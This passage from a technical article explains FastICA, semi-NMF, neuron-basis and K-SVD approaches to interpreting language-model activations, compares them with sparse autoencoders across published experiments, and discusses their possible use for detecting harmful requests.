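4. Update each vector to w⁺ = E[x̃ tanh(wᵀx̃)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀx̃)] w.
5. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix W and replace it with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W. This makes them perpendicular and stops two components from settling on the same direction.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the vectors stop turning, apart from changes of sign.

After whitening, PCA has nothing left to rank, and the only thing left to choose is a rotation. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that rotation has about 2.7 million free angles. FastICA chooses it to maximise a contrast, which for each component is

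(E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of log cosh is about 0.375 for a Gaussian and 0.10 for a clean on-off feature present on 1% of tokens, so the direction of that feature has a high contrast. The tanh in step 4 is the derivative of log cosh.

Kurtosis would be a simpler contrast, but a few outliers can dominate it. In a whitened space with 2,304 dimensions, a typical activation has a length of about 48. A direction that points straight at one token's activation gives that token a score of 48, and 48⁴ is about 5.3 million. Even in a sample of a million tokens, that token adds 5.3 to the average fourth power, so the direction looks highly non-Gaussian even though it represents nothing. The log cosh of 48 is only about 47, which hardly affects the average. The log-cosh contrast is a quick substitute for negentropy, an entropy-based measure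 of non-Gaussianity, and *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm* (2018) reports that it can differ greatly from negentropy.

Multiplying W by the whitening matrix gives a matrix with one row per component. The dot product of a row with an activation is that component's score, and the matching column of the matrix's inverse is the direction to add when steering. In the earlier steering example, the first coordinate was a concept plus an unrelated property, and the second was the unrelated property alone. If the concept and the property are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA will find the right vectors for the concept without labels, which are (1, −1) for detection and (1, 0) for steering, up to scale.

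### What ICA cannot separate

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions. If a model has more features than that, some of them won't get their own component, and the scores of the others will include interference from features with overlapping directions.

ICA also cannot separate features whose strengths are Gaussian. Whitened Gaussian data looks the same from every angle, so it contains no information about which rotation is correct. In FastICA, the two terms of step 4 cancel for such data, so the update has no preferred direction. ICA can handle one Gaussian feature, but if there are two or more, it can find only the subspace they span.

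The independence assumption is false for language, where violent vocabulary and harmful intent often occur together, but the resulting error is small when the correlation is weak. Whitening and step 5 force the scores of any two components to be uncorrelated, so ICA can't represent two correlated features exactly. If the features' strengths have a correlation of 0.1, they are about 84 degrees apart in the whitened space, but ICA's components must be 90 degrees apart. If the error is split evenly, each component is off by about 3 degrees. At a correlation of 0.5, each is off by 15 degrees. In the earlier example, PCA was off by 45 degrees at any nonzero correlation.

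When the model x = As is wrong, FastICA still returns highly non-Gaussian directions. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that it then amounts to projection pursuit, an older technique for finding views of data that show structure. The components may still be worth reading, but they are not guaranteed to be the features.

### The 2023 comparison

An early and influential case for SAEs over ICA came from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They compared SAE latents with ICA components, principal components, single coordinates of the residual stream and random directions, across the layers of Pythia-70M. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions. The comparison used 150 components per method and scored each one by automated interpretability:

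1. Measure the component's score on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 highest-scoring fragments and ask for a description.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and have it predict the scores on five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the baselines in the last layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which Cunningham and colleagues explain with the central limit argument. Across their SAE latents, kurtosis had a weak positive correlation with interpretability (0.24 in their text, 0.15 in their table).

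They weren't sure the comparison was fair. FastICA converged so slowly that they fitted it to about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they generally trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million. One of the researchers later wrote that ICA with more data might beat their baseline, although it was unclear how much more data would help a method that can't learn an overcomplete dictionary. SAE latents also have a threshold that sets weak scores to zero, which ICA and PCA components lack. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers kept only a fixed number of ICA and PCA components active on each token, equal to the average number of active SAE latents. This closed only a small part of the gap.

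The result is mainly of historical interest because the model was tiny, and Heap and colleagues later found that automated interpretability scores barely distinguish large trained models from random ones. The study's other main test compared SAEs only with PCA and left out ICA. The researchers changed the name a model predicts in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" by copying components from a sentence with a different name. SAEs needed fewer components than PCA to produce the same change in the output.

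### Getting FastICA to converge

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA, partly because off-the-shelf FastICA often fails on language-model activations. The 2023 baseline used an unoptimised version that ran on ordinary processors. ICA Lens, their own pipeline, runs on GPUs and makes three changes:

- **Row normalisation.** It scales every activation to length one before centring, so that a few very long activations can't dominate the whitening.
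- **A relaxed stopping rule.** FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped turning. ICA Lens also accepts one in which 95% have, and flags the rest as unstable.
- **Refitting.** If a layer still fails, it halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

They fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer from a sample of general text. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged with the full 768 components.

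| Activations | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised | 8 | 10 |

Most of the increase from 2 layers to 10 comes from normalisation. The relaxed rule then adds two layers by accepting fits that the strict rule would reject.

ICA can converge even when the components it finds are noise. It converged on nine layers with just 1,000 normalised activations, which is far too few to determine 768 directions reliably. A component from a converged run may also fail to reappear from a different random start. Anyone relying on a component for safety work should fit ICA at least twice, preferably on different text, and check that a close match appears each time.

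Normalisation also discards the length of each activation, which protects against the length artefacts described in the previous section. However, anyone steering with these components has to choose a scale for the original activations.

### What the components respond to

Liu and Han had expert annotators audit 50 randomly chosen converged components from each model. For each component, the annotators read the highest-scoring texts on the side with the strongest score, proposed a label, and tested it on new prompts. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a token in advice not to fight before "dragon" (a video game monster), but only 0.2 in a similarly worded sentence about leaving before dinner. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence.

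A second expert then wrote new prompts for each high-confidence label, some that should activate the component and some that should not. This expert judged that 121 of the 127 labels were supported and the other six were partly supported.

This is better evidence than an automated score, since a wrong label could have failed on the new prompts. However, the second expert knew the original label, wrote the prompts and also did the scoring, so the scores may have been too generous. The audit did not include SAE latents, principal components or random directions, so it doesn't show that ICA components are easier to label than those. Many of the ICA components are also simple. Of the 143 that the annotators assigned a type, 54 respond to particular words and 11 to letters or other surface forms, such as words beginning with B. Heap and colleagues also found many single-word latents in random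 networks, so a random-weight control would be useful here.

Kurtosis seems useful for deciding which components to read. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of these ten received a high-confidence label. Six of the ten were among the eight components that nobody could label.

But sorting by kurtosis favours simple features. Liu and Han measured how much context each component needs. They gave the model only the last few tokens before a high score, then lengthened the passage until the component was again among the strongest. Components with higher kurtosis generally needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Harmful intent often depends on a whole request, so a component for it might have a modest kurtosis and rank well below the components for single words. Components that need a lot of context were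 often most common in the middle layers, so those layers are a sensible place to start looking.

A component's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. In one example, the word "bank" means a river bank, but the preceding text is about a financial bank and the words that make the meaning clear come later. The finance components are active at "bank", which is correct given the preceding text. For the same reason, a low score early in a request is poor evidence that the request is harmless.

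### Sparse probing and deletion tests

Liu and Han ran two SAEBench tests. In sparse probing, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, which builds a dictionary with little training. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat Matryoshka SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries.

The comparison with PCA is the more informative one. A full set of ICA components is an invertible linear transformation of a full set of principal components, so a probe using all the components would do about equally well on either. ICA's advantage with a few components must therefore come from its choice of axes, unless row normalisation also helped and PCA was run without it. The two methods also produce similar numbers of candidates, so a larger search can't explain the gap.

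ICA performed about as well as the SAEs, even though the SAEs had more candidates, with about 16,000 latents in Gemma's case. This suggests that most of the general concepts in these datasets don't need an overcomplete dictionary. The results are weaker evidence about small differences between ICA and the SAEs, because Chanin found that differences in one-latent scores below about 0.035 are unreliable when they come from single runs.

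The other test, TPP, deletes the components for one class at a time. ICA did better than the public SAEs when the test deleted a small or medium number of components. Its effect on the intended probe rose quickly, while its effect on the other probes stayed fairly low. With more deletions, the SAEs caught up and in some cases overtook ICA. Deleting 500 components removes much more of ICA's basis, and the side effects grow, according to the project's website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*.

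Dictionary size explains some of this. The test splits each ICA component into a positive and a negative half, so a full GPT-2 fit has 1,536 halves, and 500 deletions remove a third of them. The same number removes 3% of a 16,384-latent SAE. The early lead has a similar explanation, since each ICA component tends to carry more of the activation than one SAE latent does. Comparing the methods at equal changes to the activation would be fairer than at equal numbers of deletions. Chanin also advises against using TPP at all, so the sparse-probing result deserves more weight.

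### How far ICA and SAEs agree

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Most components had a moderate match. Among the 50 components audited in each model, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44, the lowest between 0.08 and 0.10, and the highest between 0.68 and 0.75.

The formula used earlier for random directions gives a cosine of about 0.09 between any given component and the closest of 16,384 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The median match is therefore far above chance, but the weakest Gemma match is no better than chance. Even a cosine of 0.43 leaves over 80% of the component's squared length unexplained.

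In the examples checked, neighbouring SAE latents with a moderate or high cosine similarity to the ICA component were active on the text where that component scored highest, while those with the lowest similarity were inactive. So some pairs seem to respond to related things despite pointing in different directions. Such partial agreement would be expected if an SAE splits among several latents what ICA has to put in one component. ICA also requires scores to be uncorrelated, which pulls its directions away from those of features that occur together.

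In a sentence about a visit to the bank, ICA scores also stayed raised over "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on single tokens. The SAE's sparsity probably explains much of this difference, because it sets weak scores to zero. A score that persists may be more convenient for monitoring a whole request, but it is harder to trace to the word that caused it.

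Liu and Han suggest using the overlap to check SAE labels. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma latent "positive affirmations and encouragement", and they label its ICA neighbour "female-centered narrative". The latent scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel, beauty and cheese, and 77.0 when they made the subject a man. The score fell to 40.8 when they also changed his interests to cars, football and video games. They take this as support for a gendered reading, but changing the interests lowered the score more than changing the gender. Neuronpedia's label looks incomplete, and Liu and Han's may be too.

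### No test on safety concepts yet

None of these experiments tested for refusal, harmful intent or deception, but a few audited components respond to related topics. One in layer 12 of Gemma responds to accusations of bad behaviour, and one in layer 19 of Qwen responds to language about following or breaking rules. The second expert rated their labels 8 and 10 out of 10, respectively. Both components respond to what a text is about, so the Gemma component could activate on a news report accusing a politician of fraud but might not activate on a request for help committing fraud. The Qwen component would be a poor detector of violations because it also responds to language about obeying rules.

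The models are also small, and they are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. ICA was therefore very unlikely to find a refusal component in them comparable to one in a chat model. Fits for larger models are becoming available, and by August 2026 Liu's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face included one for a Qwen base model with nine billion parameters. Beyond that size, memory becomes a constraint because the pipeline loads all the activations at once. A million activations from Llama 3.1 8B already take up about 16 GB at standard precision, and ICA Lens' *Future projects* lists models with 27 billion parameters or more as a difficulty.

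A direct test would be to fit ICA to a chat model's activations on a mixture of ordinary conversations and harmful requests, with enough harmful requests to produce a visible tail. Researchers could then compare the best component with a difference-in-means direction on held-out requests. Because refitting ICA takes little compute, they could repeat this with different proportions of harmful requests to find out how rare these can be before the component disappears.

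## Fitting non-negative and semi-non-negative factorizations

In PCA and ICA, scores can be negative, so one component can subtract what another adds. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) also approximates a data matrix X as DZ, but it prevents this cancellation by requiring that X, D and Z have no negative entries.

### Why adding without subtracting gives parts

Suppose X holds neuron activations, and one neuron is at zero on some token. NMF cannot subtract one component from another, so an exact reconstruction requires every component active on that token to have zero weight on that neuron. A component that covers many neurons would violate this requirement on many tokens, so NMF tends to find components that cover only a few neurons each. When NMF is applied to pictures of faces, the components can be parts such as eyes and noses.

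The usual algorithm starts from random positive values and alternates two multiplicative updates:

Z ← Z ⊙ (DᵀX) / (DᵀDZ)

D ← D ⊙ (XZᵀ) / (DZZᵀ)

The multiplication ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. Each ratio compares the data with the current reconstruction DZ. If the reconstruction is too small where a component is strong, the ratio is above 1 and the score grows. The product of positive numbers is positive, so the algorithm needs no separate step to enforce the constraint. However, a score that reaches zero stays at zero, because each update only multiplies it.

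*An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the factorization is not unique. It also describes scoring new data by keeping D fixed and updating only Z.

### Semi-NMF for signed activations

Plain NMF can't reproduce negative numbers, and many activations are negative. In GPT-2, MLP neuron activations go no lower than about −0.17. But in Llama and Gemma, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be a large positive or negative number.

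Every way of forcing the data to be non-negative has a drawback. Setting negative entries to zero discards information. Adding a constant to every entry means that zero no longer stands for an inactive neuron, which undermines the argument about parts. Splitting each coordinate into a positive and a negative half keeps all the information but doubles the size of the data.

Semi-NMF instead lets D have entries of either sign and keeps only Z non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it rather than NMF for this reason when decomposing models that take both images and text, and adds a penalty on the sum of the scores. Unlike a PCA component, a semi-NMF component needs interpreting only for positive scores, and a score of zero means it contributes nothing.

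An early application to transformers was *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Yun, Chen and colleagues. They learned a dictionary with non-negative scores from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and used it mainly to study linguistic patterns.

The semi-NMF updates are

D ← XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Z ← Z ⊙ √( ([DᵀX]₊ + [DᵀD]₋Z) / ([DᵀX]₋ + [DᵀD]₊Z) )

Here [A]₊ keeps the positive entries of A and sets the rest to zero, and [A]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The first line is ordinary least squares, with a small constant λ to keep the inverse stable.

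The table shows one round of updates for three tokens, two neurons and two components, with λ = 0. Each pair in the activation and reconstruction rows lists the two neurons' values, and each pair of scores lists the two components' values.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Starting scores | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Reconstruction after updating D | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
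| Scores after updating Z | (1.73, 1.41) | (0.82, 2.45) | (3.24, 2.60) |
| New reconstruction | (1.73, −0.32) | (0.82, 1.63) | (3.24, −0.64) |

Updating D gives the components (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first component's dot product is 2 with token 1's activation and −1 with the other component. In the update to the first component's score on token 1, the numerator is 2 plus the other component's current score, 1, times the size of the negative dot product, also 1, which gives 3. The denominator is the first component's squared length times its current score, 2 × 2 = 4. The score falls from 2 to 2√(3/4), or about 1.73. Over the three tokens, the squared error falls from 3 to 0.53.

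On token 1, the second neuron is at zero, even though both components are active and have weight on it. The reconstruction gets close to zero because the two weights nearly cancel, which plain NMF would not allow. The argument about parts therefore applies only partly to semi-NMF, because no component can be subtracted as a whole but components can still cancel on individual neurons.

### Building components from groups of neurons

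The main study of semi-NMF in language models is by Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, which predates Shafran's work on mixtures of factor analysers. They decompose the activations of MLP neurons instead of the residual stream. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of sentences and record the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer on every token.
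2. Draw the starting scores uniformly between 0 and 1 and the starting dictionary from a normal distribution.
3. Update D.
4. In each component, keep the 1% of neurons with the largest weights of either sign and set the rest to zero.
5. Update Z.
6. Rescale the components and their scores so that neither can grow without limit, and repeat from step 3.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each component keeps about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, or 1%. In GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, each component keeps 5%.

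Anyone repeating this should use the starting values in step 2, which come from the study's appendix. The main text swaps the two distributions, which would make about half the starting scores negative, but the multiplicative update needs non-negative scores.

Step 4 limits each component to few enough neurons to inspect. It also rules out many alternative solutions, because a mixture of two components usually involves more than 1% of the neurons. It would make little sense in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special role.

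To steer with a component, they convert it into a residual-stream direction. Each neuron j adds a fixed output vector vⱼ to the stream, multiplied by its activation. A component with weight dⱼ on neuron j therefore corresponds to the direction

f = Σⱼ dⱼvⱼ

They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components to several layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. The training text was only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia. If a sentence has about 20 tokens, the text yields roughly 4,000 activations per layer, or ten per component when there are 400 components.

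### The detection score

GPT-4o-mini described each component from the tokens with the highest scores, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation in each sentence, and averaged these values over each set of five. The detection score is

log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

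With averages of 0.30 and 0.15, the score is 0.69.

Over 75% of components scored above zero in the layers and models tested. They generally scored at least as high as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and higher than small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. Using more components usually raised the scores, but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

A score above zero is only weak evidence that a component matches its description, because an unrelated component would score above zero about half the time by chance. The ratio can also be misleading. Averages of 0.05 and 0.01 give a score of 1.61, more than twice the score for 0.30 and 0.15, although the first two averages are much closer together.

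Many components might also pass this test by responding to particular words. One published example responds to the word "resonate". The instructions for writing descriptions are to give the simplest connection between the tokens, and those for writing neutral sentences are to avoid any related token. A component for violent vocabulary would therefore do well even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a crime report. The high scores in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2 fit this explanation, because attention can add little context there. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations in that layer mix fewer concepts and are easier to decompose, which may also be true.

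Finally, the test uses the components' directions but not the semi-NMF scores. A component can get a low semi-NMF score because another one fits the activation better, whereas cosine similarity treats each component separately. For a monitor, cosine similarity takes less compute, but recomputing the scores with D fixed might separate overlapping concepts better.

### Steering compared with SAEs and difference-in-means

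The steering test used the 100-component factorizations and continuations of the prompt "I think that". To make steering strengths comparable across methods, Shafran and colleagues adjusted each direction to reach seven target values of KL divergence, a measure of how much steering changes the next-token probabilities. They tried both signs at each value and sampled eight continuations per setting, which gave 112 continuations per direction. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency, and the main result uses the harmonic mean of the two ratings.

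| Method | Directions tested | Data used to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | All 100 components | 200 sentences |
| Small SAE | All 100 latents | The same 200 sentences |
| Public SAE | 100 random latents | General text |
| Difference-in-means | One per concept found by semi-NMF or an SAE | 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without |

Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by claiming that semi-NMF outperforms difference-in-means. In early layers, all methods tended to produce the concept but made the text less fluent.

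Setting strength by KL divergence keeps any method from getting a better range of strengths than another. However, the reported result for each direction is the best of its 14 combinations of strength and sign, with no separate data to confirm the choice. Suppose a useless direction has a true average rating of 0.30 in every setting, and sampling noise in the measured averages has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 14 measured averages will be about 0.47 on average. Picking the best setting inflates the scores more than it distorts the comparison between methods, since all methods got the same 14 attempts, but it favors methods with more variable results.

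The comparison with difference-in-means is less fair. In later layers, the description of a semi-NMF component or SAE latent was based on the output tokens that its direction promotes or suppresses most. The steering test then checked whether that direction made the model write about the described concept. The difference-in-means direction was computed from example sentences but tested on the same concept, which came from another method's direction.

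Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA, citing AxBench and work by Cunningham and colleagues as evidence that both methods do worse than SAEs in causal tests. This evidence is weak because AxBench tested only one principal component per concept and neither study tested interventions with ICA. So it is still unclear whether semi-NMF steers better than the other classical methods.

They checked the judge against human judgments on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which is good enough for comparing averages over many directions.

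### How much the SAE baselines show

The small SAEs seem to provide the cleanest comparison with semi-NMF because they used the same data and number of components. Shafran and colleagues tuned them extensively, training 252 in total, or 18 for each of 14 layers, across two designs with three learning rates and three sparsity levels each. Even so, weak sparsity settings made latents fire on too many tokens, and strong ones left many latents dead, meaning they never fired. For Gemma, the researchers had to drop sparsity from the rule for choosing the final SAE because that criterion favoured SAEs with many dead latents.

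Dead latents were a known problem in MLP layers. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that when a dictionary had twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret. More latents stayed active when the encoder and decoder had separate weights.

With so little data, an SAE is at a disadvantage because it has to learn an encoder. For Llama, an encoder with 100 latents has 1.4 million weights, and a few thousand tokens aren't enough to determine them well. Semi-NMF has no encoder and fits each token's scores directly. The comparison is good evidence that semi-NMF is the better choice for a few hundred sentences, but it is weak evidence about how SAEs perform with normal amounts of training data.

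The public SAEs did have enough data, but they were tested on random latents. Arad and colleagues found that few latents strongly affect the output, so a random sample understates the best ones. The semi-NMF components were not filtered either, so the test fairly compares a typical component with a typical latent. But 100 components fitted to 20 concepts will mostly describe prominent patterns in those sentences, while an SAE with tens of thousands of latents also has many for obscure patterns. Someone looking for deception needs to know whether a dictionary contains one good component for it, which the average quality of the components doesn't show. The labels were also uneven in the detection test and the early-layer steering test, because the public latents kept their Neuronpedia descriptions.

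### More components and different starting values

Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 components and left larger numbers for future work. The main obstacle is probably the score matrix, because the algorithm keeps a score for every component on every token. For 16,384 components and 100 million tokens, the matrix would need about 6.6 terabytes at standard precision. An SAE avoids this by computing scores in batches and discarding them. Online versions of NMF also work in batches. Shafran and colleagues suggest replacing the multiplicative updates with projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and sets negative scores to zero. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, still describe large-scale comparisons as limited.

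Fitting more components may also require more varied text. If the data contain only a few dozen concepts, extra components have to split those concepts or fit noise, which may be why larger factorizations did worse in Gemma's layer 12.

The updates can also settle on different solutions from different random starting values, and step 4 makes this more likely because it removes neurons that might have become useful later. Shafran and colleagues chose random values for simplicity and left better choices for future work. As with ICA, a component that appears in only one of several runs deserves little trust, and refitting on a few thousand tokens takes little compute.

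The study used base models, as the ICA experiments did, so it offers no evidence about refusal. The obvious next step for a safety concept is to fit semi-NMF to a chat model's answers to a few hundred similarly worded harmful and harmless requests. The experiment would be easy because the method works with little data.

### Shared neurons for the days of the week

Semi-NMF also shows the neurons that related components share. Shafran and colleagues fitted it to 200 sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factorized the resulting dictionary, reducing 400 components to 200, 100 and then 50. In GPT-2 Small, components for individual days merged into broader ones such as "weekend" and then "day of the week". The reverse happens as SAEs grow, with one latent often splitting into several narrower ones.

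They tested this structure by amplifying neurons in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday components raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and an increase of 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 150. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons slightly raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raised "Sunday".

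This is stronger evidence than the merging, which could partly reflect a dataset only about time. If harmful requests have a similar structure, a shared group of neurons might respond to harm in general, while smaller groups respond to weapons or fraud. But weekdays are an unusually uniform set of concepts, and harmful requests have much less in common on the surface.

### The case for single neurons

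Components made from small groups of neurons are easy to interpret only if the neurons are reasonably meaningful. For several years most researchers assumed they weren't, because so many neurons are polysemantic. Several studies in 2026 challenged this assumption. One of them, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026), found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model computes its output.

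*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated inputs turned out to be offshoots of one original pattern. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself".

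Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the list of weaker activations one reads. The separation of poles matters for semi-NMF because a signed dictionary can use either pole. A component with a negative weight on a neuron includes that neuron's negative pole, which plain NMF could not represent.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two prompts that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would help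 explain why summing the output vectors of a group of neurons gives a useful steering direction.

It is less clear how many neurons matter on each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Reading a large model neuron by neuron is therefore a lot of work even if each neuron is clear, and grouping neurons could reduce that work.

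In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, a factorization of MLP activations might not need an overcomplete dictionary, and the limit on the number of components would matter less than it does for PCA or ICA on the residual stream. The 400 components tested so far would still be far too few for a layer with 14,336 neurons.

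Clean neurons also weaken the case for factorizing them, since a single neuron may be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels, and they steered about as well as trained methods. Shafran and colleagues did not compare their components with single neurons. A simple test would be to steer with each component and then with only its largest neuron, at the same KL divergence. If the single neuron steers as well, the component's other 142 neurons add little.

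## Choosing between classical sparse dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

PCA and ICA return at most as many components as an activation has dimensions, and researchers have so far fitted semi-NMF with only a few hundred components. K-SVD is the classical method closest to an SAE, because it also learns an overcomplete dictionary and represents each token with only a few of its vectors. Both try to reconstruct the activations from sparse scores with as little error as possible, and they differ mainly in how they compute those scores. K-SVD runs a separate search for every token, while an SAE passes every token through the same trained encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to this per-token search, and the accuracy lost through the approximation is called the amortisation gap.

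### Searching for the scores

Finding the best k vectors for a token is NP-hard, so K-SVD relies on an approximate search such as matching pursuit:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary vector.
3. Choose the vector with the largest dot product, ignoring signs, and use the dot product as its score.
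4. Subtract the score times the vector from the residual.
5. Repeat from step 2 until k vectors have scores.

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows how the search can make scores more accurate. When the first two features are on together, the activation is −w₃, and the SAE encoder gives them scores of ½ each instead of 1. Matching pursuit restricted to positive scores gives ½ to whichever it picks first and ¾ to the other. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen scores together after each choice, gives the correct scores, 1 and 1.

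But K-SVD also allows negative scores, which here lead it to pick the wrong feature. The dot product of the activation with w₃ is −1, so K-SVD reconstructs the activation perfectly with a score of −1 on w₃, the one feature that is off. A better search wouldn't fix this, because this is the sparsest exact reconstruction. An SAE can't make this mistake because its scores are never negative.

### What a single pass loses

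O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE encoder can't compute every score correctly when a model has more features than dimensions and at least two features can be on at once. Before ReLU, a latent's score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so when features 1 and 2 are both on, the first latent's score is its score for feature 1 alone plus a contribution from feature 2. This is correct only if feature 2 contributes nothing. The same is true of every pair, so each latent would have to respond only to its own feature. With N features this takes N independent readouts, but an activation with M dimensions allows only M.

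The argument also applies to SAE designs that keep only the largest scores, because these designs leave the surviving scores unchanged. They may still pick the right latents, though. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the errors occur or how large they are.

O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with sparse coding, which searches for each token's feature strengths by gradient descent. They used synthetic data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. The correlation between true and estimated feature strengths was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. The advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others, as in real text.

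On real activations, sparse coding's better search made no clear difference to interpretability. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 vectors on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens, and scored 500 components per method by automated interpretability. The median score was about 0.6 for both SAE latents and sparse-coding components, and 0.83 for an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer.

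This was a weak test of sparse coding, which had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE and, as the researchers acknowledge, was not well optimised. The 0.83 result is more interesting because it suggests that a better encoder can help without any search, although automated interpretability scores are weak evidence on their own.

### K-SVD step by step

K-SVD alternates between computing scores and improving the dictionary:

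1. Start with random dictionary vectors of length one.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and compute every token's scores by matching pursuit.
3. Take one dictionary vector dⱼ and collect the tokens that use it. From each of their activations, subtract the contributions of all the other components.
4. Put what remains in the columns of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. Replace dⱼ with the first left singular vector, and its scores with the first right singular vector times the largest singular value.
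5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every dictionary vector, then go back to step 2.

Step 4 finds the single direction that best explains whatever the other components leave over.

Older implementations handled tens of thousands of samples with hundreds of dimensions, far too few for a language model. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up by updating many dictionary vectors in parallel and processing 65,536 activations at a time. With 20 active components per token, learning 4,096 vectors from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B took about eight minutes on a machine with 128 processor threads and no GPU. They estimate that the standard algorithm would have taken over 30 days. With 80 active components, the same DB-KSVD run would take nearly four hours.

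The description of step 3 of the method in their paper appears to have a sign error. It subtracts dⱼ's contribution from the reconstruction error when it should add that contribution back.

The search needs little more arithmetic than an SAE encoder. For 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the first round of dot products takes about 38 million multiplications, the same as the encoder. If the dot products between all pairs of dictionary vectors are already in memory, each further round only has to update 16,384 numbers, so eighty rounds add less than 4% to the arithmetic of the first. Larger dictionaries are harder to handle because of memory. The table of pairwise dot products for 131,072 vectors takes up about 69 GB at standard precision.

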